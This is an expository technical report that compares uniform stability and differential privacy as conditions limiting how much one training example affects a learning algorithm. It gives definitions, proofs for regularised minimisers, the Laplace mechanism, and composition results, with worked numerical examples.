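# Uniform stability and differential privacy: two ways to say that one training example hardly matters

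## Background: learning from a sample and swapping one example

Uniform stability and differential privacy are conditions on learning algorithms, the procedures that turn a dataset into a model. Both limit how much an algorithm's results can change when one example in any dataset is replaced with another. Uniform stability requires the models trained on the two datasets to have errors of similar size on every test case, while differential privacy requires the algorithm to return each possible model with similar probability on both datasets. Uniform stability comes from statistics and learning theory, where it is used to prove that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data. Differential privacy comes from research on confidential databases and turned out to serve the same purpose.

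### The learning problem

The standard set-up starts with a set of possible examples and an unknown probability distribution P over that set. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) describes it in similar terms. In the most familiar case, an example z is a pair (x, y) of a description and a label, such as an email and whether it is spam. A dataset S = (z₁, …, zₙ) consists of n independent draws from P. A learning algorithm A takes S and returns a model A(S). The algorithm may be deterministic, so that the same dataset always yields the same model, or randomised, so that the model also depends on random choices made during training.

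A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how badly a model w does on an example z, on a scale from 0 (no error) to 1. For a yes-or-no rule the usual choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Two averages of this loss matter:

- the training loss, L(w, S) = (ℓ(w, z₁) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ)) / n, which anyone holding the dataset can compute;
- the population loss, L(w, P), which is the expected value of ℓ(w, z) on a fresh example z from P, and which nobody can compute because P is unknown.

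The generalisation gap is L(A(S), P) − L(A(S), S). A large positive gap means that the model has overfitted by learning chance patterns in the sample that do not recur in the population.

Why should there be a gap at all? Suppose first that someone fixes a model w before looking at any data. The n losses on the dataset are then independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean L(w, P), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

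Pr[ |L(w, S) − L(w, P)| > t ] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For a model fixed before the data are drawn, the chance that the training loss on 1,000 examples differs from the population loss by more than 0.05 is at most 1.4%. But a learning algorithm uses the data to choose its model, usually for its low loss on those examples. The losses of A(S) on z₁, …, zₙ are then no longer independent draws with the population loss as their mean, so the inequality does not apply.

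### A model that memorises

Training loss can be much lower than the loss on new data. Suppose x is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the label y is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, independent of x. No rule can predict such labels better than chance. Consider an algorithm that stores its dataset as a lookup table. The resulting model returns the stored label for any x in the table and 0 for any other x. Its training loss is 0. A new x is almost surely not in the table, so the model returns 0 and is wrong half the time. The gap between the two losses is 1/2, whatever the size of the dataset.

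If every label is 0 instead, the same algorithm again has a training loss of 0, but now its population loss is also 0. So we can't determine from a training loss of 0 alone whether a model is perfect or worthless.

Statisticians knew this problem well in the 1970s. In *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, Devroye and Wagner (1979) consider a rule that classifies a new point by a vote among the training points within a fixed radius r. If r is smaller than every distance between two training points, only a training point's own label counts when the rule classifies it, so the training error is zero whatever the true error is. They note that with M possible labels, the worst-case probability (over all distributions) that the training error differs from the true error by more than ε is one for every ε below 1 − 1/M. For two labels that threshold is 1/2, which equals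 the lookup table's gap.

The usual remedy in practice is to set some data aside. If we leave m examples out of training, the model is independent of them, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average loss on this holdout set with m in place of n. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this independence lasts only until someone uses the holdout results to choose the next model. In a companion paper, *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, Devroye and Wagner (1979) remark that one rarely has m extra observations, and that anyone who had them would add them to the training data. We therefore also want to know what we can prove about the gap from the training data alone.

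### Limit the class, or study the algorithm

The classical answer is uniform convergence. If the algorithm chooses from a simple enough class of models, then with high probability the training loss is close to the population loss for every model in the class at once, including the one the algorithm returns. For yes-or-no rules, the VC dimension measures this simplicity. It is the largest number of points on which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

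This correctly gives no bound for the lookup table, since lookup tables can produce any pattern on any finite set of points and so have infinite VC dimension. But the class of nearest-neighbour rules, which label a new point by a vote among its k nearest training points, also has infinite VC dimension. With k = 1, such a rule memorises, and its training error is zero whenever the descriptions x have a continuous distribution. With large k, the training error becomes a reasonable estimate of the true error, as Devroye and Wagner prove in the same paper. The size of the class therefore does not distinguish these two cases. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) gives a more modern example. For stochastic gradient descent (training by many small corrections, each from one or a few examples) on a standard family of convex problems, uniform convergence over all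 models that minimise the training loss yields no meaningful bound.

The alternative is to look at the algorithm itself. As Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) explain in *Stability and Generalization*, uniform convergence bounds the chance that some model in the class has a large gap, whereas they bound the chance that the one model the algorithm returns has a large gap. They do this by sensitivity analysis, working out how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Stability is the main rival to uniform convergence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls it probably the only other widely used technique for proving generalisation bounds, which is a little strong, since Steinke and Zakynthinou also list compression schemes, which cover algorithms whose output depends on only a few of the examples.

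Two datasets are neighbouring if they have the same size n and differ in exactly one example. Some papers remove an example instead of replacing it, which matters little because a replacement is one removal and one addition. Bousquet and Elisseeff define their conditions by removal and observe that if removing any example changes the loss by at most some amount, replacing one changes it by at most twice that amount. Privacy papers use the same two conventions, and converting from removal to replacement also doubles the parameter. The rest of this report uses the replace-one convention.

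Suppose the lookup table's dataset contains the example (0.37, 1), and we replace it with (0.82, 0). The model's answer at x = 0.37 changes from 1 to 0, so its loss on the example (0.37, 1) jumps from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. Its answers everywhere else stay the same. A fresh x equals 0.37 with probability zero, so the swap does not change the average loss on new data.

The lookup table therefore counts as perfectly stable if the change in loss is averaged over fresh data. This weak kind of stability is enough to make the leave-one-out error a reliable estimate of the error on fresh data. The leave-one-out error is computed by removing each example in turn, training on the rest and testing on the removed example. For the lookup table with coin-flip labels it is near 1/2, which is correct. To show that the training loss is reliable, one has to measure the change in loss on the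 examples that were added or removed.

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, for any algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, the expected gap equals the expected drop in loss on a new example when that example replaces one in the training set and the model is retrained. In the coin-flip world, the lookup table has an expected loss of 1/2 on an example it has not stored and 0 on one it has. The difference, 1/2, equals the table's expected gap.

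### The same in what respect?

So a learning algorithm whose output hardly changes under a swap should have a small gap. We can define "hardly changes" in terms of the model's loss or the distribution of the algorithm's output. Uniform stability requires that, for any two neighbouring datasets and any test point, the two models' losses differ by at most a small number γ. Differential privacy requires that, for any two neighbouring datasets, the algorithm returns a model in any given set with nearly the same probability, where two parameters, ε and δ, specify how close the probabilities must be.

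Swapping one training example can barely change the loss and still change the output detectably. Suppose an algorithm computes a good list of parameters and then writes its first training example into their hundredth decimal places. If the loss depends smoothly on the parameters, swapping that example changes the loss at every test point by a negligible amount. Yet anyone who reads the parameters can tell which of the two examples the algorithm used. Whether that matters depends on how the output will be used, and much of the theory of uniform stability and differential privacy is about which uses require which condition.

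### Two origins

Stability is the older of the two lines of work. Liu and Lu trace it to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 work on an early form of the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. Rogers and Wagner (1978) proved the first bounds of the kind that later authors built on, in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*. They studied rules that label a new point from its k nearest training points, and showed that the mean squared difference between the true error and the leave-one-out error is at most A/n, where the constant A depends only on k and the number of labels.

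The reason is an early form of the swap argument, which is easy to see from a lemma in Devroye and Wagner's paper on potential functions. For any rule that ignores the order of the examples, the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out error and the true error is at most 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that deleting one training example changes the decision at a fresh point. For a k-nearest-neighbour rule, the deletion can matter only if the deleted example was among the k nearest, which has probability k/n, so the bound is (1/2 + 3k)/n. With k = 5 and 10,000 examples, the leave-one-out error is typically within about 0.04 of the true error, for every distribution and in any number of dimensions.

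This earlier work covered particular families of rules and mostly concerned the leave-one-out error. Bousquet and Elisseeff extended it into a general theory. They defined several notions of stability, some of which average over random datasets. The strongest, uniform stability, must hold for every dataset and every test point. They used it to prove bounds on the gap whose failure probability falls exponentially, and showed that a large class of methods in use satisfies it, including support vector machines and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed a logarithmic factor that had remained in these bounds after several earlier improvements.

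Differential privacy began separately from this work. In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues published *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, which considers a trusted server that holds a sensitive database and adds random noise to its answers to questions about the data. They wanted a guarantee that the answers would reveal little about any one person. Their definition compares two databases of n entries that differ in a single entry, and requires every possible record of questions and answers to have nearly the same probability under both. They called this property ε-indistinguishability, and it was later renamed differential privacy.

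The 2006 paper already describes its aim as letting a user learn about a population while protecting the privacy of the individuals in the sample. In the journal version, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with a smoker, Alice. A study may show that smoking is associated with lung disease, and an observer who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at high risk. The definition allows that conclusion but ensures that the observer would reach it with nearly the same probability whether or not Alice's record was in the study. This is close to a description of a model that has not overfitted, which depends on the population and hardly at all on any one example in the sample.

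Frank McSherry, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, first suggested the connection in 2008 or earlier, according to Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*. For some years it was folklore among a few experts, in a weak form that concerned only the average gap. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) proved a version that holds with high probability. They needed it for adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst asks new questions of the same dataset based on earlier answers. Bassily and colleagues then sharpened the result and gave differential privacy a second name, max-KL stability, to mark its connection to earlier work on stability.

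The two lines of research had met, though not everyone regarded them as one subject. Five years later, Steinke and Zakynthinou still described the methods for proving generalisation as in general incompatible and incomparable. That is too pessimistic for this pair, because with a bounded loss, differential privacy implies uniform stability, though uniform stability does not imply differential privacy.

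## Uniform stability: the loss at every point barely changes

### The definition

Fix a loss function ℓ and a dataset size n. A deterministic learning algorithm A has uniform stability γ with respect to ℓ if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every example z.

Uniform stability requires the bound to hold for every dataset, including those that the distribution P would practically never produce. It must hold for all n positions in the dataset and any replacement, including an outlier or a mislabelled example. It must also hold at every test point, including the removed example and its replacement, where the change is usually largest. The lookup table has γ = 1 because these two points are included.

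The definition does not involve P, so we can work out γ from the algorithm and the loss alone, with no assumption about where the data come from. The drawback is that a single unusual dataset can make γ large.

Uniform stability covers all datasets and test points, but only for a given loss function. As Steinke and Zakynthinou point out, the loss is part of the definition, and the same algorithm can be stable under one loss and unstable under another. For example, suppose an algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging n observations between 0 and 1. Swapping one observation moves the average by at most 1/n, so γ is 1/n under the loss |w − z| and at most 2/n under the squared loss. But suppose the loss is 0 if the estimate lies within 0.1 of z and 1 otherwise. If the average is 0.5 and z is 0.6, any swap that lowers the average raises the loss from 0 to 1, so γ = 1.

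With losses between 0 and 1, every algorithm has γ ≤ 1, and an algorithm that ignores its data has γ = 0. But a useful algorithm can't have γ far below 1/n. We can turn any dataset into any other by replacing its n examples one at a time, and each replacement changes the loss at z by at most γ, so the losses from any two datasets differ by at most nγ. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.00001, replacing the whole dataset would change the loss at any point by at most 0.1. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when γ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Later work allows larger values, of order 1/√n, which Feldman and Vondrák (2019) describe as the common case in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*.

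### Randomised algorithms

For a randomised algorithm, write A(S, r) for the model that it returns on dataset S with random seed r. The seed (which might set the initial weights of a neural network) is independent of the data. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, extended uniform stability to this case by averaging over the seed before comparing. In replace-one form, which Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, also use, the condition is

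|Eᵣ ℓ(A(S, r), z) − Eᵣ ℓ(A(S′, r), z)| ≤ γ

for all neighbouring S and S′ and every z. The test point z comes first and the coin flips afterwards, so nobody gets to pick the worst z for the particular model that came out.

A stricter version requires the deterministic algorithm A(·, r) to have uniform stability γ for every fixed seed r. This implies the averaged version, because an average of differences that are each at most γ is also at most γ. The converse is false, and the averaged version can hold with a much smaller γ. For example, suppose an algorithm picks one training example at random and predicts that example's label for every x. A swap matters only if the algorithm picks the swapped example, which has probability 1/n, so under the 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) the averaged version holds with γ = 1/n. With the seed fixed, the algorithm always picks the same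 position in the training set, and replacing the example there can flip every prediction, so the stricter version requires γ = 1.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) uses a condition in between. The algorithm is run with the same seed on both datasets, and the squared difference, averaged over seeds, must be at most γ². In the example, the difference is at most 1 and is nonzero with probability at most 1/n, so the condition holds with γ = 1/√n, or 0.01.

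The choice of version determines what we can conclude about a single trained model. Hardt and colleagues use the averaged version to bound the generalisation gap averaged over both the dataset and the seed. This version allows a small fraction of runs to fail badly. For example, an algorithm that returns a lookup table with probability 1/100, and otherwise ignores its data and always predicts 0, has γ = 0.01 in the averaged sense, even though one run in a hundred memorises the whole dataset. Seed-by-seed stability rules this out. Because the seed is independent of the data, any theorem about deterministic stable algorithms then applies to the run that actually took place.

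Elisseeff and colleagues had to add a condition to draw conclusions about single runs from the averaged version. The seed must consist of many independent parts, and changing any one of them must barely change the loss. The occasional memoriser violates this condition because its behaviour depends on a single coin flip. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's mean-square condition bounds the typical size of the gap over seeds without requiring every seed to be stable.

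### Why a penalty on large parameters gives stability

The stable methods so far have been toy examples, but Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that practical methods such as ridge regression are stable too. These methods are regularised, meaning they minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large parameters. The argument is short enough to give in full.

Let a model be a vector w of parameters. Assume that the loss is convex in w, so that its value at a point between two models is never above the corresponding weighted average of their losses. Assume also that it is L-Lipschitz, meaning that |ℓ(u, z) − ℓ(w, z)| ≤ L‖u − w‖ for all u, w and z. On the dataset S, the algorithm returns the vector w that minimises

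F(w) = (ℓ(w, z₁) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ))/n + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Let S′ contain z′ in place of zᵢ, let F′ be the corresponding objective, and let w′ be its minimiser. We want to bound the distance D = ‖w − w′‖.

1. The penalty makes the minimum sharp: F(u) ≥ F(w) + (λ/2)‖u − w‖² for every u. To see this, move a fraction t of the way from w to u. The average loss there is at most the weighted average of its values at w and u, and the penalty is below its own weighted average by exactly (λ/2)t(1 − t)‖u − w‖². Since F cannot be lower there than at its minimum, F(w) ≤ (1 − t)F(w) + tF(u) − (λ/2)t(1 − t)‖u − w‖². Rearranging, dividing by t and letting t shrink to 0 gives the claim.

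2. Apply this to F at the point w′, and to F′ at the point w. Adding the two inequalities gives λD² ≤ [F(w′) − F′(w′)] + [F′(w) − F(w)].

3. F and F′ share the penalty and n − 1 of the losses, so nearly everything on the right cancels. What remains is [ℓ(w′, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ)]/n + [ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′)]/n. By the Lipschitz condition each bracket is at most LD, so λD² ≤ 2LD/n, and therefore D ≤ 2L/(λn).

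4. Two models at distance D have losses within LD of each other at every test point. Hence γ ≤ 2L²/(λn).

With n = 10,000, L = 1 and λ = 0.1, the parameters move by at most 0.002 and γ is at most 0.002. Replacing any one of the 10,000 examples with any other example changes the loss at each test point by at most 0.002.

The constants in the literature differ slightly. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem gives the same value once we convert their penalty and remove-one convention. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2018) gives 4L/(λn) for the distance, because it uses the sharpness of the minimum for only one of the two minimisers.

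The factor 2 is the best possible. Let w be a number between −1/2 and 1/2, let every example be −1 or +1, and let ℓ(w, z) = 1/2 + zw, which has L = 1. (The derivation also works when w is restricted to a convex set such as this interval.) When the minimiser is inside the interval, it equals −1/λ times the average of the examples. If the sample is evenly split between −1 and +1, the minimiser is 0, and changing one example moves it by exactly 2/(λn).

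Without the penalty (λ = 0), the minimiser in the same problem goes to one end of the interval: −1/2 if the +1s are in the majority, and 1/2 if the −1s are. If there are 5,001 of one and 5,000 of the other, changing a single example can move w from one end to the other, which changes the loss at each test point by 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that their approach is unsuited to algorithms that only minimise the training loss, and that a stable algorithm has to tolerate some training error.

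The choice of λ determines how much error we accept. A larger λ gives a smaller γ but pulls the parameters towards zero regardless of the data. Feldman and Vondrák report that, for convex problems in general, the expected loss is best when λ and γ are both of order 1/√n. With n = 10,000 and L = 1, λ = 0.01 gives γ ≤ 0.02.

The derivation doesn't require a differentiable loss, so it covers the hinge loss of support vector machines, which has a kink. Bousquet and Elisseeff's version omits the constant offset that the standard method adds to its predictions, and they left open whether one could include it.

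### Yes-or-no predictions

Convexity and the Lipschitz condition exclude the 0–1 loss, as they must, because under that loss a deterministic classifier whose predictions depend on the data at all has γ = 1.

Suppose that two datasets S and T lead to different predictions at some x. If we turn S into T by replacing one example at a time, the prediction at x must change at some step, between two neighbouring datasets. When x is paired with the label predicted just before that change, the loss goes from 0 to 1. As Bousquet and Elisseeff observe, the uniform stability of such a classifier can therefore only be 0 or 1, and 0 means that the algorithm always returns the same function.

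This has little to do with how good the classifier is. For example, the rule that predicts the majority label of its 10,001 training examples for every x has γ = 1 because of datasets that split 5,001 to 5,000. If 70% of the population has label 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that label 1 fails to win a majority is below e^(−800). An analyst who knew P could ignore such datasets, but uniform stability is defined by the worst case over all datasets, however unlikely.

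One solution is to let the classifier return a real number f(x) whose sign gives the label, and to use a loss that changes gradually. With labels y of −1 and +1 and a chosen margin θ > 0, Bousquet and Elisseeff set the loss to 0 when yf(x) ≥ θ, to 1 when yf(x) ≤ 0, and to 1 − yf(x)/θ in between. If a swap changes f(x) by at most b, it changes this loss by at most b/θ. In the example with λ = 0.1, suppose f(x) is the inner product of w and x, and every description x has length at most 1. Then f(x) changes by at most 0.002, so with θ = 0.5, γ ≤ 0.004. The margin loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate. However, it counts correct answers with yf(x) below θ as partial errors.

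A real-valued output helps only if swapping one training example can't change it much. Suppose a k-nearest-neighbour rule reports the share of its k neighbours that have label 1, and the loss is the absolute difference between that share and the true label. A swap changes at most one of the k votes, so γ ≤ 1/k, which is 0.01 when k = 100. Bousquet and Elisseeff give only the trivial value of γ for nearest-neighbour rules under this loss, which is right for k = 1 but too pessimistic for larger k.

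The other option is to randomise. If the majority rule instead predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of 1s in its data, its expected 0–1 loss at any point changes by at most 1/n. This is equivalent to picking a training example at random and copying its label, and like that rule, it satisfies only the averaged version of stability. Fixing the random seed makes the classifier deterministic again, and γ returns to 1 for any seed where the predictions depend on the data.

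Training on random subsets has a similar effect. Elisseeff and colleagues analyse subbagging, which trains a base method on many random subsets of p examples and averages the resulting models. A swapped example appears in a given subset with probability p/n. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, subbagging's averaged stability is therefore at most p/n times the base method's stability on p examples.

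### Averages instead of worst cases

Several weaker conditions replace some of the worst cases with averages. Hypothesis stability bounds the absolute change in loss at a fresh test point, averaged over random datasets and test points. Pointwise hypothesis stability measures the change at the removed or replaced example itself, still averaged over datasets. On-average stability also lets increases and decreases in that loss cancel, which leaves little more than the expected generalisation gap. Uniform stability implies all of these, since an average can't exceed the worst case, but it can be much stricter. Under the 0–1 loss, the one-nearest-neighbour rule has γ = 1, but Elisseeff and colleagues show that its hypothesis stability is at most 1/n, since the removed example is rarely the one nearest to a fresh point. For the k-nearest-neighbour rule, the simplest bound on hypothesis stability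 is k/n, which suggests a small k, whereas the bound of 1/k on the uniform stability of the vote share favours a large k. Bousquet and Elisseeff found the first result counter-intuitive, since a vote among many neighbours seems more robust to noise. The weaker conditions cover more algorithms, but according to Feldman and Vondrák most of them control only the mean or the mean square of the generalisation gap, whereas uniform stability makes large gaps exponentially unlikely.

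### What uniform stability leaves open

Uniform stability restricts the algorithm's output only through the loss, so the output can change by any amount as long as the loss stays the same. Wu and colleagues give the extreme case of a constant loss function, under which every algorithm has γ = 0, even if neighbouring datasets lead to models that are arbitrarily far apart. In a less artificial case, reordering the hidden units of a neural network can change its parameters greatly without changing any of its predictions. An algorithm could also attach a complete copy of its training data to the model file. If the loss depends only on the model's predictions, the attachment has no effect on γ.

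Argument stability excludes large movements by bounding the distance between the parameter vectors themselves. The first three steps of the derivation showed that the regularised minimiser satisfies this with distance 2L/(λn). Argument stability also does not depend on a particular loss. If neighbouring datasets give parameters within distance D of each other, the algorithm has uniform stability KD under every K-Lipschitz loss, including losses not considered during training.

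But a very small movement can reveal the example that caused it, even when the algorithm encodes no data in distant decimal places. In the problem with examples of −1 and +1, the regularised minimiser is −1/λ times the sample average, so multiplying it by −λn gives the sum of the examples. Anyone who knows λ and 9,999 of the 10,000 examples can compute this sum and subtract the known examples to find the last one.

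## Differential privacy: the distribution of outputs barely changes

If an algorithm adds enough random noise to its output, an observer who knows all but one of the training examples can no longer work out the remaining one. Differential privacy defines how much noise is enough.

### The definition

A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(S) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ W] + δ

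for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set W of possible outputs. Both datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's own random choices. The case δ = 0 is known as pure differential privacy, or ε-differential privacy.

As with uniform stability, the definition covers even very unlikely datasets. The inequality also holds with S and S′ exchanged, so when δ = 0 the ratio of the two probabilities always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. Dwork and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even against an observer who knows both datasets in full and only wants to find out which one the algorithm used.

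Any rule such an observer uses corresponds to a set W, where the observer guesses S if the output lies in W and S′ otherwise. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and that the rule wrongly guesses S in 5% of runs on S′. Then it correctly guesses S in at most about 5.5% of runs on S, which is hardly better than guessing at random.

With δ = 0 and a finite list of outputs, it is enough to check each output separately, because the probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its members. With δ > 0, checking each output separately is not enough. For example, an algorithm might publish its first training example together with a random whole number between 1 and a billion. Each output has probability at most one in a billion, so each passes the check when δ is that size. But the set of all outputs containing the example z₁ has probability 1 if z₁ comes first in the dataset and 0 if another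 example has replaced it.

The factor e^ε is close to 1 + ε when ε is small; for ε = 0.1 it is 1.105. Because it multiplies the probability, it constrains rare events tightly. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance on S′, pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1 allows it at most a 1.105-in-a-million chance on S. The same definition implies that an output that is impossible on one dataset must be impossible on all of them.

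The additive term δ relaxes this for events rare enough to ignore. Dwork and colleagues consider an algorithm that publishes each record in full with some small probability p. Swapping one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most p, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = p. With 1,000 records and p = 0.001, it publishes one person's complete record on average. They reject this "lottery", and to exclude it δ has to be far below 1/n. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives typical values of δ ≤ 10⁻⁶ and ε ≈ 1. Total variation stability, which keeps only the additive term, would also need a bound far below 1/n to exclude the lottery, and then the output could hardly depend on the data.

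The definition involves no loss function or test point. The output can be a vector of parameters, a table of counts or a paragraph of text, and the condition applies to every detail of it. An algorithm that writes its first training example into the hundredth decimal places of its parameters can have a tiny γ, but it is not differentially private for any δ below 1.

### Why the algorithm must be random

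Suppose that A is deterministic and (ε, δ)-differentially private with δ < 1. Take any two neighbouring datasets S and S′, and let W contain only the output A(S). Then Pr[A(S) ∈ W] = 1, and the definition gives

1 ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ W] + δ.

Since A is deterministic, the probability on the right is either 0 or 1. If it were 0, δ would have to be at least 1. So it is 1, and A(S′) = A(S). Replacing examples one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so A returns the same output on every dataset.

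This argument holds for any ε, so even a very weak guarantee such as ε = 50 requires randomness. Uniform stability does not require randomness in general, since the regularised minimiser is deterministic and stable. The random seed must also stay secret, because the algorithm is deterministic to an observer who knows the seed.

### Adding noise to an average

Social scientists used randomised response, a survey technique that Dwork and colleagues trace to Warner (1965), long before differential privacy was defined. Each respondent answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and falsely otherwise. Either reply is then at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other. With ε = 0.1, respondents tell the truth only 52.5% of the time. An analyst can correct for the false answers on average, but with 1,000 respondents, the estimated share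 whose true answer is yes has a standard error of about 0.32, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

The Laplace mechanism does much better by adding noise once, to the final result, but someone trustworthy must hold the true data. Suppose we want the mean of n = 1,000 values between 0 and 1.

1. Find the sensitivity, which is the most that the result can change when one example is replaced. For the mean it is 1/n = 0.001.

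2. Draw noise Y from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is e^(−|y|/b)/(2b). The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε, so here b = 1/(nε), which is 0.01 for ε = 0.1.

3. Publish the mean plus Y.

To see that this is private, let m and m′ be the means of two neighbouring datasets. The ratio of the densities at any output t is

e^(−|t − m|/b) / e^(−|t − m′|/b) = e^((|t − m′| − |t − m|)/b) ≤ e^(|m − m′|/b) ≤ e^(0.001/0.01) = e^0.1.

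The first inequality holds because the distances from t to m and to m′ differ by at most the distance between m and m′. The bound holds at every t, so it also holds for the probability of any set of outputs. The mechanism is therefore 0.1-differentially private with δ = 0. For example, if the two means are 0.500 and 0.501, the densities at t = 0.490 are 18.4 and 16.6, and their ratio is 1.105.

The published mean is within 0.03 of the true mean of the data with probability 95%. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.014, about the same as the maximum sampling error of a mean of 1,000 values, 0.016. With more data the noise soon becomes negligible, because it shrinks as 1/n while sampling error shrinks as 1/√n. At n = 100,000 the scale of the noise is 0.0001, and the sampling error can be as large as 0.0016.

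The same method works for any numerical result with bounded sensitivity. If the result is a list of numbers, the sensitivity is the largest possible sum of the absolute changes, and each number gets its own noise. In a histogram, replacing one example lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the sensitivity is 2 however many bins there are. Dwork and colleagues note that earlier methods added noise in proportion to the number of bins.

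We can also add noise to the regularised minimiser when each example is −1 or +1. With λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, a swap moves the minimiser by at most 0.002, so noise of scale 0.02 gives ε = 0.1. An observer who knows the other 9,999 examples can repeat the calculation to estimate the missing one, but this also multiplies the noise by λn = 1,000. The estimate then has an error of scale 20, while the two possible values are only 2 apart.

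### Post-processing

If A is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so is any procedure that runs A and then applies a function f to the output, provided that f does not use the dataset directly.

The proof has two cases. If f is deterministic, then f(A(S)) lies in a set V exactly when A(S) lies in the set W of outputs that f maps into V. The definition applies to W, so the inequality holds for V with the same ε and δ. If f is random, the inequality holds for each fixed outcome of its random choices, and so it holds on average over them.

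The function f may use other databases, unlimited computing power or information that becomes available only years later. It may also be discontinuous. If we report only whether the noisy mean above exceeds 1/2, a swap still changes the probability of each answer by a factor of at most e^0.1. Uniform stability, by contrast, can be lost when the output is processed. The exact mean of 1,000 values has γ = 0.001 under the loss |w − z|, but if we round it to 0 or 1, a single swap can change the result from 0 to 1, and γ becomes 1.

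### Composition

A statistic that looks harmless alone can reveal private information when compared with another. In Steinke's example, an employer regularly receives an exact count of employees being treated for cancer, sees it rise by one on the day a new employee joins, and can infer that the new employee is probably being treated. If the counts are differentially private, we can calculate how much they reveal together.

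Suppose A₁ is ε₁-differentially private. An analyst sees its output a and then chooses a second algorithm A₂, which is ε₂-differentially private. The probability of seeing a and then c on the dataset S is

Pr[A₁(S) = a] · Pr[A₂(S) = c].

When we replace S with S′, the first factor is multiplied by at most e^(ε₁) and the second by at most e^(ε₂). The choice of A₂ may depend on a, but a is the same on both sides of the comparison, so A₂ is too. The pair of outputs is therefore (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. Basic composition is the general result that the ε's and δ's add up, so k algorithms that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private, even if the analyst picks each one after seeing all the earlier outputs. Practitioners often speak of a privacy budget, a total ε that they divide among the analyses they want to run.

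For pure differential privacy, we can't improve on the sum. Steinke shows this with k noisy answers whose true values all rise by the full sensitivity when one example changes. If every noisy answer is above both of its possible true values, the probability ratio is exactly e^(kε). But this requires all k noise terms to be positive, which has probability 2^(−k). If we accept a small δ, we can ignore such unlikely outcomes.

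To make this precise, define the privacy loss of an output as the logarithm of the ratio between its probability on S and its probability on S′. For an ε-differentially private algorithm, the loss always lies between −ε and ε. Its average is much smaller, at most ε²/2, because the probabilities on each dataset must add up to 1, so outputs that are more likely on S have to be balanced by outputs that are less likely. The losses of k algorithms add up like the steps of a random walk, with a total drift of at most kε²/2 and a typical spread of at most ε√k. The result is advanced composition: for any δ′ > 0, k algorithms that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, with

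ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε²/2.

Suppose we want to publish 100 different means from the same 1,000 people, with a total ε of 1. Under basic composition, each mean gets ε = 0.01, and the noise has scale 0.1. Under advanced composition with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, each can have ε ≈ 0.0187, and the scale falls to about 0.053. The advantage grows with the number of means k, since the noise increases with √k instead of k. For a few analyses, the basic bound is better. For example, ten algorithms with ε = 0.1 have a total of 1 by simple addition and 1.7 by the advanced formula. Adaptive composition also makes differential privacy useful for reusing a dataset many times.

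### Groups, and the two conventions for neighbours

If two datasets differ in k examples, k single replacements turn one into the other. Each replacement multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε and adds at most δ, so the total factor is at most e^(kε) and the additive term is at most (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))δ. For a family of five with one example each and ε = 0.1, the factor is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65.

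Here the privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of changed values, not to its square root. If ten of the 1,000 values rise from 0 to 1, the mean rises by 0.01 and the density ratio is e^(10ε) at every output above the new mean. Such outputs occur half the time on the new dataset, so a small δ can't cover them.

Setting k = n shows that a useful algorithm can't have ε far below 1/n, just as it can't have γ far below 1/n. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.00001, replacing the entire dataset would change every probability by a factor of at most e^0.01.

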